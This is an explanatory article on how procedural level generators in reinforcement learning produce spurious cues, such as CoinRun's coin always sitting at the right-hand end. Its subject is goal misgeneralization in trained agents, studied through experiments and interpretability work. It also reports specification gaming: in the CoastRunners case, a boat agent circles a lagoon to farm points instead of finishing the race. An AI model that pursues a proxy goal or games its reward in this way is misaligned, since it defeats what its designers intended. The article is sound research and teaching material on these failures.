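# Level generator artifacts that create spurious cues for the rewarded goal

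## Level generators, rewarded goals and spurious cues

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Much of the training takes place in games and simulations, which can be built by a program called a level generator. From a random number and a few settings, the generator lays out a maze, a stretch of platform game or a simulated room, and it can produce as many as the researcher wants. The levels may differ in almost every detail and still have something in common. If the generator always puts a coin at the right-hand end, then the right-hand end predicts the reward as well as the coin does. A learner that heads for the coin and one that simply runs right will earn the same reward in training, and the difference between them will show only when someone moves the coin.

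### Agents, rewards and returns

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, usually an image of the screen, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and produces a number called the reward. One attempt at a level is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The agent's policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that it uses to choose actions from observations. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that this sum may not exist if an episode can go on forever. Researchers usually solve this by capping the number of steps or by shrinking later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With a discount, the agent gets a higher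 return the sooner it reaches the rewarded goal.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), for example, an agent sees a colour image of an 8 by 8 maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Each step that doesn't reach it gives −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't found the object. The undiscounted return is therefore 0.1 for an agent that reaches the object in ten steps and −20 for one that never does. The agent never receives a description of its task, so whatever goal it learns has to come from the images and rewards.

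### From a seed to a level

Procedural generation creates levels automatically by rule instead of by hand. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes each level as defined by a small number of configuration variables. Often the only variable is the seed, the number that starts the generator's pseudo-random choices, and the same seed always gives the same level. Kirk and colleagues treat the seed as a "context" that stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about the level except the set of available actions. The training and test sets are then different sets of seeds.

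The most important game for this subject is CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for taking the coin, and the episode ends when the agent takes it, dies or uses up 1,000 steps. There are 2³² possible seeds, so an agent that gets a new random seed each episode will hardly ever see the same level twice.

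### Why researchers moved to generated levels

Researchers turned to level generators because agents were memorising. For years the standard tests were Atari video games, where agents were trained and tested on the same game and could score well by memorising it. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) describes Brute, a method that searches for a good sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. At one time it outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. In their own maze experiments, Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward, separately for every training maze, so that no general rule about which objects to collect could exist. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the best possible training reward, which they could only have done by remembering individual mazes.

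In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on one hand-made level of a Zelda-like game. The agent scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but it did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random on three of the four other hand-made levels.

Generated levels let researchers measure the problem. On CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained a small network on 100 levels, and it solved 99% of those but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels the figures were 89% and 88%, and with an unlimited supply they were 91% and 90%. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the agent with the unlimited supply saw roughly two million levels, each exactly once, so memorising particular levels was no use to it.

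CoinRun then became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) designed to test generalization more broadly, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they deliberately returned to the older practice of training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first. In most games the agents became competent at the early levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. In most games, agents trained on few levels also scored much higher on those levels than on test levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) still tests generalization this way, training agents on 20 CoinRun levels and testing them on 500 unseen ones.

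### What two million levels can have in common

All of CoinRun's two million levels had the coin at the far right. The comparison of training and test scores could not bring this to light, because the test levels came from the same generator and had their coins in the same place. A policy that ignored the coin and ran right would have scored equally well on both sets, and by the standard measure its generalization would have been excellent. (Trained agents do in fact often run past a coin that somebody has moved.)

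Justesen and colleagues had already warned that training on generated levels can lead to "overfitting on a higher level", meaning to the generator's whole distribution instead of to any single level. Their generator for Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, creates this risk because it always puts the player in the lowest empty row and the goal in the highest row. It varies the roads, water and forest in between. They estimate that the generators for their four games can each make between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels, depending on difficulty, but in every Frogs level the goal is above the player. Their best Frogs agent won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the hand-made ones, though the goal's row may have had nothing to do with that failure.

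Procgen's designers aimed for as much variety as possible. The generator usually places an object by picking uniformly among the valid locations, "occasionally subject to game-specific constraints", and these constraints are one source of regularities. The list of what varies in CoinRun includes the platform sections, crates and obstacles, but not the coin's position at the end of the level. In the platform game Ninja, the rewarded mushroom is also at the end of the level, and in Climber the final platform always holds a star. These placements make sense because a platform game in which the coin might lie next to the starting point would be a poor test of running and jumping. Procgen's Maze puts its cheese at a random spot, so researchers who wanted the cheese always in one corner had to modify the generator.

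Changing the seed is also an imprecise way to find spurious cues, because it changes every varying feature of the level at once and leaves the fixed features as they were. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar objection to benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone, which they say limit the precision of experiments. Their survey recommends combining procedural generation with factors that the researcher can control directly. The coin's position would be an obvious factor to control.

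### Cues, goals and distinguishing levels

A cue is any feature of the observation or the level from which the agent can predict reward. A spurious cue predicts reward in the training levels, but the designer did not intend the agent to pursue or rely on it. In CoinRun as published, the coin and the right-hand end of the level are both cues and predict reward equally well, so the right-hand end is spurious only because the designer intended the agent to pursue the coin.

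The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, here reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in the training levels, here reaching the right-hand end. A distinguishing level is one where pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. The distinction comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025), which illustrates it with a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the corner.

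A training set of four mazes is enough to show how a spurious cue works. Suppose the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for anything else, with no discount, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. One policy goes to the cheese wherever it is, and the other goes to the top-left corner and stays there. In the first version of the training set, the cheese is in that corner in all four mazes. The second version is the same except that the cheese in maze D is in a dead end well away from the route to the corner.

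| Maze | All cheese in the corner: "go to the cheese" | All cheese in the corner: "go to the corner" | Cheese moved in D: "go to the cheese" | Cheese moved in D: "go to the corner" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the first version, the two policies earn the same return in every maze, so the reward does not favour either one during training. Adding four thousand more mazes of the same sort would not help. Which policy the agent learns depends on other things, such as which feature its network picks up more easily. In the second version, maze D is a distinguishing level, and the corner policy's return is lower by a quarter on average. If only one maze in a thousand were like D, the average shortfall would be a thousandth, and whether training responds to a difference that small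 is an empirical question.

Moving the cheese does not always produce a distinguishing level. If the new spot lies on the only route to the corner, the mouse that is heading for the corner runs into the cheese on its way and earns its 1 regardless. If there are two equally short routes and the cheese lies on one of them, the result depends on which route the mouse happens to take. The formal definitions allow for this by way of regret, which is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent gets there:

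regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, and V is the expected return under the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing, for a chosen margin C, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than C on that level. They call it non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. The corner policy has a regret of 1 in maze D and zero in mazes A, B and C.

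### Wrong goals, lost skills and wrong rewards

A return of 0 in maze D can have more than one cause, so one has to look at the mouse's behaviour to tell which. If the mouse runs briskly to the empty corner, this is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in new levels but pursues a proxy goal. If it bumps into walls or wanders, this is a capability failure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this distinction into a formal test. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization when the reward is low and the agent's path through the level is more probable under some goal-seeking agent than under an arbitrary policy.

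Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must still have the skills it would need for the intended goal. They show both kinds of failure in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner around a three-dimensional world. When they turned the image it saw upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle, repeatedly collecting negative rewards and scoring worse than if it had done nothing. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire it, and "goal" in this literature mostly describes behaviour.

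Both failures differ from those caused by a badly written reward. The standard example of a badly written reward is the boat race game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The designers wanted the agent to finish the course, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% more than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects many similar cases, in which an agent satisfies its objective as written without doing what the designers intended.

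A simple way to tell the two problems apart is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward as written. The circling boat gets a high score, so its reward is wrong and needs rewriting. The agent that runs past a moved coin correctly gets nothing. CoinRun's reward already matches what the designers intended, and rewriting it would not help because the ambiguity is in the levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

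Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so in their usage a generator that always puts the coin at the right is a faulty specification. Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as happening even when the specification is correct. The disagreement seems to be about the word "specification". Under either usage, the reward function is correct, but the training levels are consistent with more than one goal.

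### Kinds of cue

The cues in this literature fall roughly into four kinds. A position cue is a place associated with the reward, such as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level or the corner of a maze. An appearance cue is a colour or shape. Brown and Young's agents, for example, may train on a red cross, and only a maze that separates the two features, such as one with a red diamond and a blue cross, will show which one they follow. An on-screen display can also be a cue, as in Procgen's Jumper, where a compass shows the direction and distance of the carrot the player must find. A timing cue comes from when things happen or how long an episode lasts. In a game by Shah and colleagues, training episodes lasted 25 steps and nearly always ended before the monsters were gone, so collecting shields against them nearly always seemed worthwhile.

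## What agents learned from a coin at the level's end and cheese in a corner

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in games where a place, a colour or a useful intermediate step predicted the reward, then tested them in levels where it no longer did. In one game, they moved the coin from the end of the level. As far as they knew, nobody had demonstrated goal misgeneralization in a trained agent before. They called it "objective robustness failure" at the time. Rohin Shah suggested the present name, and they adopted it for the expanded 2022 version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which lists Langosco first.

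Two of the designs came from other people. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had proposed training an agent to reach an arrow at the end of a maze and then moving the arrow. Matthew Barnett had designed a game of keys and chests. Both wanted an agent whose skills would carry over to new levels but whose goal would not.

All the games are modified versions of Procgen games. The standard training run used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agent's network received only the current image and had no memory of earlier ones.

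### A coin away from the wall

The CoinRun agent trained on the game as published, where the coin is always at the far right. Koch and colleagues then tested it on new levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent got past obstacles and enemies as competently as before, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues counted a capability failure if the CoinRun agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and a goal failure if it reached the end without the coin. Their slides for the 2022 paper show the two failures side by side, with the capability failure occurring after the contrast of the agent's image was changed. Shah and colleagues also trained a CoinRun agent with the coin at the end and found that it had learned to go to the end, though they describe their videos of it as cherry-picked.

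### How often an indifferent agent gets the coin anyway

An agent that isn't pursuing the coin will still run into it in many levels as it moves right, so a count of hits or misses means little unless we know how often that happens by accident.

For the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often the agent reached the end of the level without touching it. This gives the miss rate to expect from an agent that ignores the coin completely. With the coin visible, the trained agents missed it less often than this, even when every coin in training had been at the right-hand wall. So the visible coin probably did affect the agent a little, and the 2021 paper's statement that it generally ignores the coin "completely" goes slightly too far. But it's also possible that the agent wasn't drawn to the coin at all. If a coin in an unfamiliar spot made the agent die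 or get stuck more often, fewer episodes would finish at the wall, which would also lower the count of misses.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), at the company Aligned AI, replicated the experiment in *CoinRun*, training an agent for the same number of steps on the same number of levels. They tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down got the coin 55.50% of the time, so the agent's success rate does not by itself show that it was pursuing the coin.

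The gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance in a test of that size. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent is simply better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Its behaviour supports them: in one level it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their main interest was a proposed remedy, which belongs with the work on what learners prefer.)

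The two teams' scores apparently differ so much because they used different baselines, the script and the invisible coin. The script moves in the same direction as the trained agent but has none of its skill, so comparing the two mixes up the effect of the coin with the effect of staying alive. An agent playing with an invisible coin keeps all its skill, so it is the better control. Both comparisons make it unlikely that the agent is mainly trying to reach the coin.

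### Cheese in the corner

Koch and colleagues tested Hubinger's idea by modifying Procgen's Maze so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. They then ran the trained agent on the original game, where the cheese is placed randomly. The agent passed turns that led to the cheese and headed for the corner. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a simplified version of this setup, an 11 by 11 grid with the cheese in the top left corner, to study how policies change during training.

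One of the team's maze networks had trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square, so the agent couldn't reach the cheese by luck on its way to the corner. It still reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

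The agent's choice was also partly predictable. A simple statistical model predicted correctly in 82.4% of mazes whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The model used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps to the cheese from the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps, which is surprising because the agent has to walk around walls. It seems that the agent is drawn to cheese that looks close and otherwise tends to go to the corner.

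Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, of the 128 at one layer of the network, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. To check that these channels influence behaviour, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most probable move at the parting square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could even send the agent to many parts of the maze by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activation values, although the agent sometimes ignored this false cheese signal, as it sometimes ignored the real cheese.

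Because this network's cheese could be in any of 25 squares, tracking it could earn rewards that running to the exact corner would miss. The agent whose cheese never moved could always earn the reward by running to the corner, so the 71.4% figure can't be assumed to apply to it. The result does show that an agent can have both the intended goal and the proxy at once, and that a maze's layout can determine which one governs its behaviour there.

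### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

In the coin and cheese experiments, the competing cues for the goal were a location and an object. Koch and colleagues wanted to remove location as a cue, so they placed the goal at random and made two visible features, colour and shape, compete instead. In the 2022 version, the agent trained on mazes in which the goal was a yellow line. In test mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). In the 2021 version, the agent trained with a yellow gem and was tested with a yellow star and a red gem, and it again followed the colour.

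This result would suit a designer who wanted the agent to seek yellow things. The experiment shows that the agent chose between colour and shape fairly consistently, even though the reward didn't favour either.

However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. In many of the 102 trials, then, the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object on the screen. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. If the line was invisible in half the trials and the agent took the gem in all of those, it must still have taken the gem in 78% of the other half to reach 89% overall.

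Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a 5 by 5 maze with no dead ends, where both shapes stayed visible, and the first agent they trained there also preferred the yellow gem. As in CoinRun, accidents affect the results. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated a score of 80% for one object as a full preference for it. Over many more training runs, they traced the apparent preference for colour to an arbitrary choice of colour channel that could change with the random seed. Brown and Young later studied colour and shape again with a larger set of objects.

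### Keys and chests

The proxy goals so far matched the reward perfectly in training, but the one in Barnett's game matches it less closely. The agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In the version that Koch and colleagues built from Procgen's Heist, the training levels have twice as many chests as keys, so every key is useful, and an agent that focuses on keys will keep coming across chests anyway. The test levels have twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless.

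The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which lowers its return when rewards are discounted. Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reason they offer is that picking up keys gives the agent something to pursue more often than opening chests does.

The agent also had a stranger habit. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and from time to time the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those keys, with chests still unopened. The display is part of the image, and the pictures of keys in it look like keys in the maze. In a training level, with keys scarce and chests everywhere, the agent would seldom have had a stock of keys on display for long, so this confusion would have cost it little. (That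 is a guess at the cause, since nobody tested it.)

The evidence here is weaker than for the coin. It is mostly descriptions of the agent's behaviour, plus a curve showing a much lower return in the test levels than in training. The curve is hard to interpret because levels with fewer chests may also contain less reward. Barnett had suggested a firmer measure, which was to compare the trained agent with two hand-programmed agents, one that plays perfectly for keys and one that plays perfectly for chests.

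When Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game, they found it hard to define the proxy goal, so they recorded the average number of keys the agent was carrying. In their distinguishing levels the agent can reach at most three chests, so a fourth key in its inventory suggests that it overvalues keys.

### What the CoinRun agent had learned

An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level might be heading for the end wall or only moving right. In ordinary levels, both goals produce the same behavior, whether or not the coin has been moved. For the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues distinguished between them by examining the two parts of the trained network.

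The agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy that picks moves, and the critic estimates from the image how much reward is still to come. Training makes moves more probable when they turn out better than the critic estimated. The two share a network but have separate final layers. After training, the actor picks moves without using the critic's estimates.

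Koch and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they say these maps don't rule out some influence from the coin. The critic's estimate was sound for the training levels, because an agent near the end wall was always about to get the coin.

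They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had been pursuing whatever the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through. The actor had therefore learned a different proxy from the critic that trained it, moving right rather than reaching the wall.

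An agent's value estimates can therefore mislead anyone trying to infer its goal from them. In CoinRun, the estimates would have suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and a prediction based on them would have been wrong every time the agent could pass through the wall. Koch and colleagues add that, for the same reason, goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the right values. However, the test is limited evidence that the agent's goal was to "move right", because the agent had never seen a level that continued beyond the wall. It shows what the agent did in one kind of unfamiliar place, where it kept moving right as it had been doing all along.

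*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could ask for help when it was uncertain. When it asked, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the move. The first agent rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had arrived there and received no reward.

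To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the screen image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features. It asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and mostly near ledges, where coins often lay in the test levels. They infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

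This evidence is indirect, because the second helper may have relied so heavily on ledges that it didn't need a fainter trace of the coin. But it is consistent with the critic's lack of response to the coin, and it contrasts with the maze network, where 11 channels track the cheese. The difference may come from training, since the maze agent had to find cheese somewhere within a block of 25 squares, while the CoinRun agent could collect every coin without looking for one.

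### Agents and devices

Describing the agent as pursuing something needs justification, because a falling stone also reaches the ground reliably, and nobody needs to suppose that it wants to. The formal definition in the 2022 paper relies on a test for this from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test compares two explanations of a path. One is that it was produced by an "agent", which chooses its moves to reach some goal but occasionally makes mistakes, and the other is that it was produced by a "device", which follows a fixed table of what to do in each immediate situation.

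In their experiments a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal. For each one, Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable the observed path would be if the triangle were heading there and making mistakes at some unknown rate, and they average over goals and rates to get p_agt. A device knows only its last move and what is in the cell ahead of it, such as a wall or an empty square. Averaging over such devices gives p_dev. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

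P(agent | path) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev)

The probabilities are tiny, so they are given here as negative logarithms, where a lower number means a better explanation. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the figures were 11.31 for agents and 18.16 for devices. The difference of 6.85 makes the agent explanation about 940 times more probable. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the figures were 37.48 for agents and 18.01 for devices, which makes the device explanation far more probable. The agent explanation was still the better one when the triangle took a clumsy route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would have done.

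Koch and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of path in a 20 by 20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent wanders (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
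| Goal moved, agent reaches it (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the wandering path fails the test, and both explanations fit it badly. The path to the old place passes as easily as the path to the new one. This is the correct result, since only the low reward shows that the old place is the wrong goal.

Koch and colleagues scripted all four paths to imitate each type of behaviour, rather than taking them from trained agents. The wandering path, for example, consists of 50 random steps unless it crosses a memorised route, which it then follows to the goal. So the table shows that the test can separate clear cases, but not that the CoinRun or maze agents would pass it.

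It is not obvious whether a CoinRun policy is better explained as an agent pursuing a goal or as a device following fixed rules. One of Orseau and colleagues' examples is a triangle that goes straight ahead and turns when it meets a wall. The device explanation beat the explanation that the triangle wants to avoid walls, by 20.09 to 45.55. A policy of running right and jumping at obstacles looks rather similar, and a short script of that sort collects more than half the coins. But a device would need a much bigger table to dodge moving enemies in thousands of different levels, which favours the agent explanation. Adding "the right-hand end" to the list of possible goals would favour it too. The verdict depends on which goals and devices one admits and how probable one thinks each is.

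Orseau and colleagues accept this, describing the resulting probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge. Koch and colleagues list practical limits: a sensible prior over goals is hard to define, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments, and the scheme doesn't fit a system with several agents. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small gridworlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the other half of the definition never specifies how low a reward has to be to count as low.

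Later work has tried to avoid dividing systems into agents and devices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from a known goal and measures how well one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues that goal with an adjustable degree of rationality. For CoinRun, one could compute and compare scores for the coin, the wall and rightward movement, but someone would still have to propose these candidate goals first. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because every behavioural test builds in assumptions about goals and agents.

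## Score displays, timers and backgrounds that reveal progress

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, the misleading cue was a location. A cue can also be something drawn on the screen that has no effect on the game, such as a clock, a score or the colour of the sky. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call an agent's reliance on such features observational overfitting. Their main example is the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog.

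### The clock in Sonic

Sonic's levels are hand-made, but a generated game with a clock on the screen would have the same problem. Song and colleagues trained the agent on 47 levels, rewarding it for moving to the right, until it reached a reward of 5,000. They then tested it on 11 levels it had never seen.

To find out which parts of the screen affected the agent, the researchers blurred one patch of the image at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. The resulting saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard in the top left corner, which includes a timer, and background objects such as clouds. Both correlate with progress, because the timer runs as the level goes on and, in a side-scrolling game, the clouds slide backwards as the character moves forwards.

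Saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use them to explain agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps as an exploratory tool. Song and colleagues also ran two experiments that changed what the agent could see.

In one experiment, researchers showed the agent only the scoreboard, and it still trained to a reward of 5,000. It couldn't see the character, the ground or any enemies, so it could only learn which buttons to press when the display looked a certain way. This works because the game is deterministic, so the same buttons pressed at the same times always lead to the same place. In a new level, the clock gives no information about where the pits are.

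In the other experiment, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one. The standard deviation between training runs was about 40, so these gains of 8% and 11% are probably real, but they are small compared with the gap between 1,250 and the 5,000 the agents earned in training. The test levels may simply offer less reward, but the scoreboard seems to account for only a little of what went wrong, and the clouds were still visible in this experiment.

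### Features that stay and features that change

Song and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. Let s be the true state of the game, such as the positions of the character and the monsters, and let θ be the level. The agent never sees s directly. It sees

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where f produces features that look the same in every level, g_θ produces features that depend on the level, and h combines the two into one picture. The character and the monsters belong to f, and the background and textures belong to g. The rules of the game are the same in every level, so a policy that uses only f earns the same reward everywhere. The generalization gap is the average reward in the training levels minus the average over all levels, and here it can only come from the policy's use of g.

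The coin at the end of a CoinRun level doesn't fit this model. The end wall looks the same in every level, so it would belong in f, among the features assumed to be safe. Adding training levels helps only against cues in g, because those cues change with each new level.

### Why many policies fit and only one generalises

A simple algebraic example shows how an agent can go wrong even if it makes no mistakes in training. Song and colleagues study the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. In its smallest one-step form, the state is a number s, the agent adds an action a, and the cost is ½(s + a)². The best action is always a = −s, which brings the state to zero.

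Suppose the agent sees two numbers, s and w·s, which represent f and g respectively. The value of w is +1 in some levels and −1 in others. A linear policy computes a = k₁s + k₂ws, where k₁ and k₂ are its weights. If the only training level has w = +1, any of the infinitely many pairs of weights with k₁ + k₂ = −1 gives a perfect score.

| k₁ (weight on f) | k₂ (weight on g) | Final state in the training level, w = +1 | Final state in a new level, w = −1 |
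|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | −½ | 0 | s |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2s |

Only the policy that ignores the second number works in both levels. The middle one does nothing in the new level, and the last one pushes the state the wrong way.

Ordinary training doesn't find the good policy. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the cost, treats the two numbers alike because they are identical in the training level. If both weights start at zero, both end at −½. In Song and colleagues' general version, each level has many irrelevant numbers, unrelated to those of the other training levels. Their formulas imply that after training on m levels from zero, the weight on f is m/(m+1) of what it should be, so half with one level and ten elevenths with ten. Starting from random weights is worse, because training leaves unchanged any part of them that doesn't affect the policy's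 actions in the training levels, and that part adds errors in new levels.

In Song and colleagues' experiments on the full problem, which runs over many steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so four times as many would about double it. Their exact formula for the one-step problem does not include this growth. They suspect that the full problem's more complicated loss surface leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

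A network with more parameters does not necessarily memorise more levels. In a memorisation test, Song and colleagues showed networks only the output of g, turned into an image, so the networks could learn nothing general. NatureCNN memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA, which had the most parameters of the three, could not memorise even 2. The larger networks also generalised better on CoinRun. Something in their architecture apparently makes memorising harder.

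If the inputs that belong to g are known, it is easy to penalise the weights applied to them. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that ignores spurious features by construction. It removed at least 99.8% of the gap in a pole-balancing task to which such features had been added. The pixels in a game screen are not labelled in this way, so *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) uses a method that doesn't need to identify the spurious ones. During training, a layer deep in the network randomly swaps neighbouring positions in its map of the image, which weakens the link between reward and the exact place where a feature appears. The paper reports better generalization on Procgen than with other methods of this kind.

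### How a background comes to predict reward

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) notes that in Procgen, the seed that sets a level's layout also sets its artwork. An agent trained on a fixed set of levels can therefore learn to infer a level's length from its background.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two levels of the platform game Ninja whose backgrounds reveal how long they take to finish. The opening scenes are the same in every way that matters, but the level with a black background takes a trained agent 24 steps and the one with a blue background takes 50. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the first opening scene is worth about 7.9 and the second about 6.1, even though the agent should move right in both.

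The critic can distinguish the two scenes only by their backgrounds. The actor doesn't need the background to choose its moves, but it shares a network with the critic, so features learned for estimating value can affect those moves too. After training on 200 levels, the critic's value estimate rose almost linearly as the agent advanced through a Ninja level, as though the critic had memorised how many steps were left. After training on 10,000 levels, this linear trend disappeared and the agent generalised better, although its value estimates were less accurate.

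This association seems to arise by chance in a small set of levels and fade in a large one. A generator could also make it permanent, for instance by using a dark theme for all its short levels.

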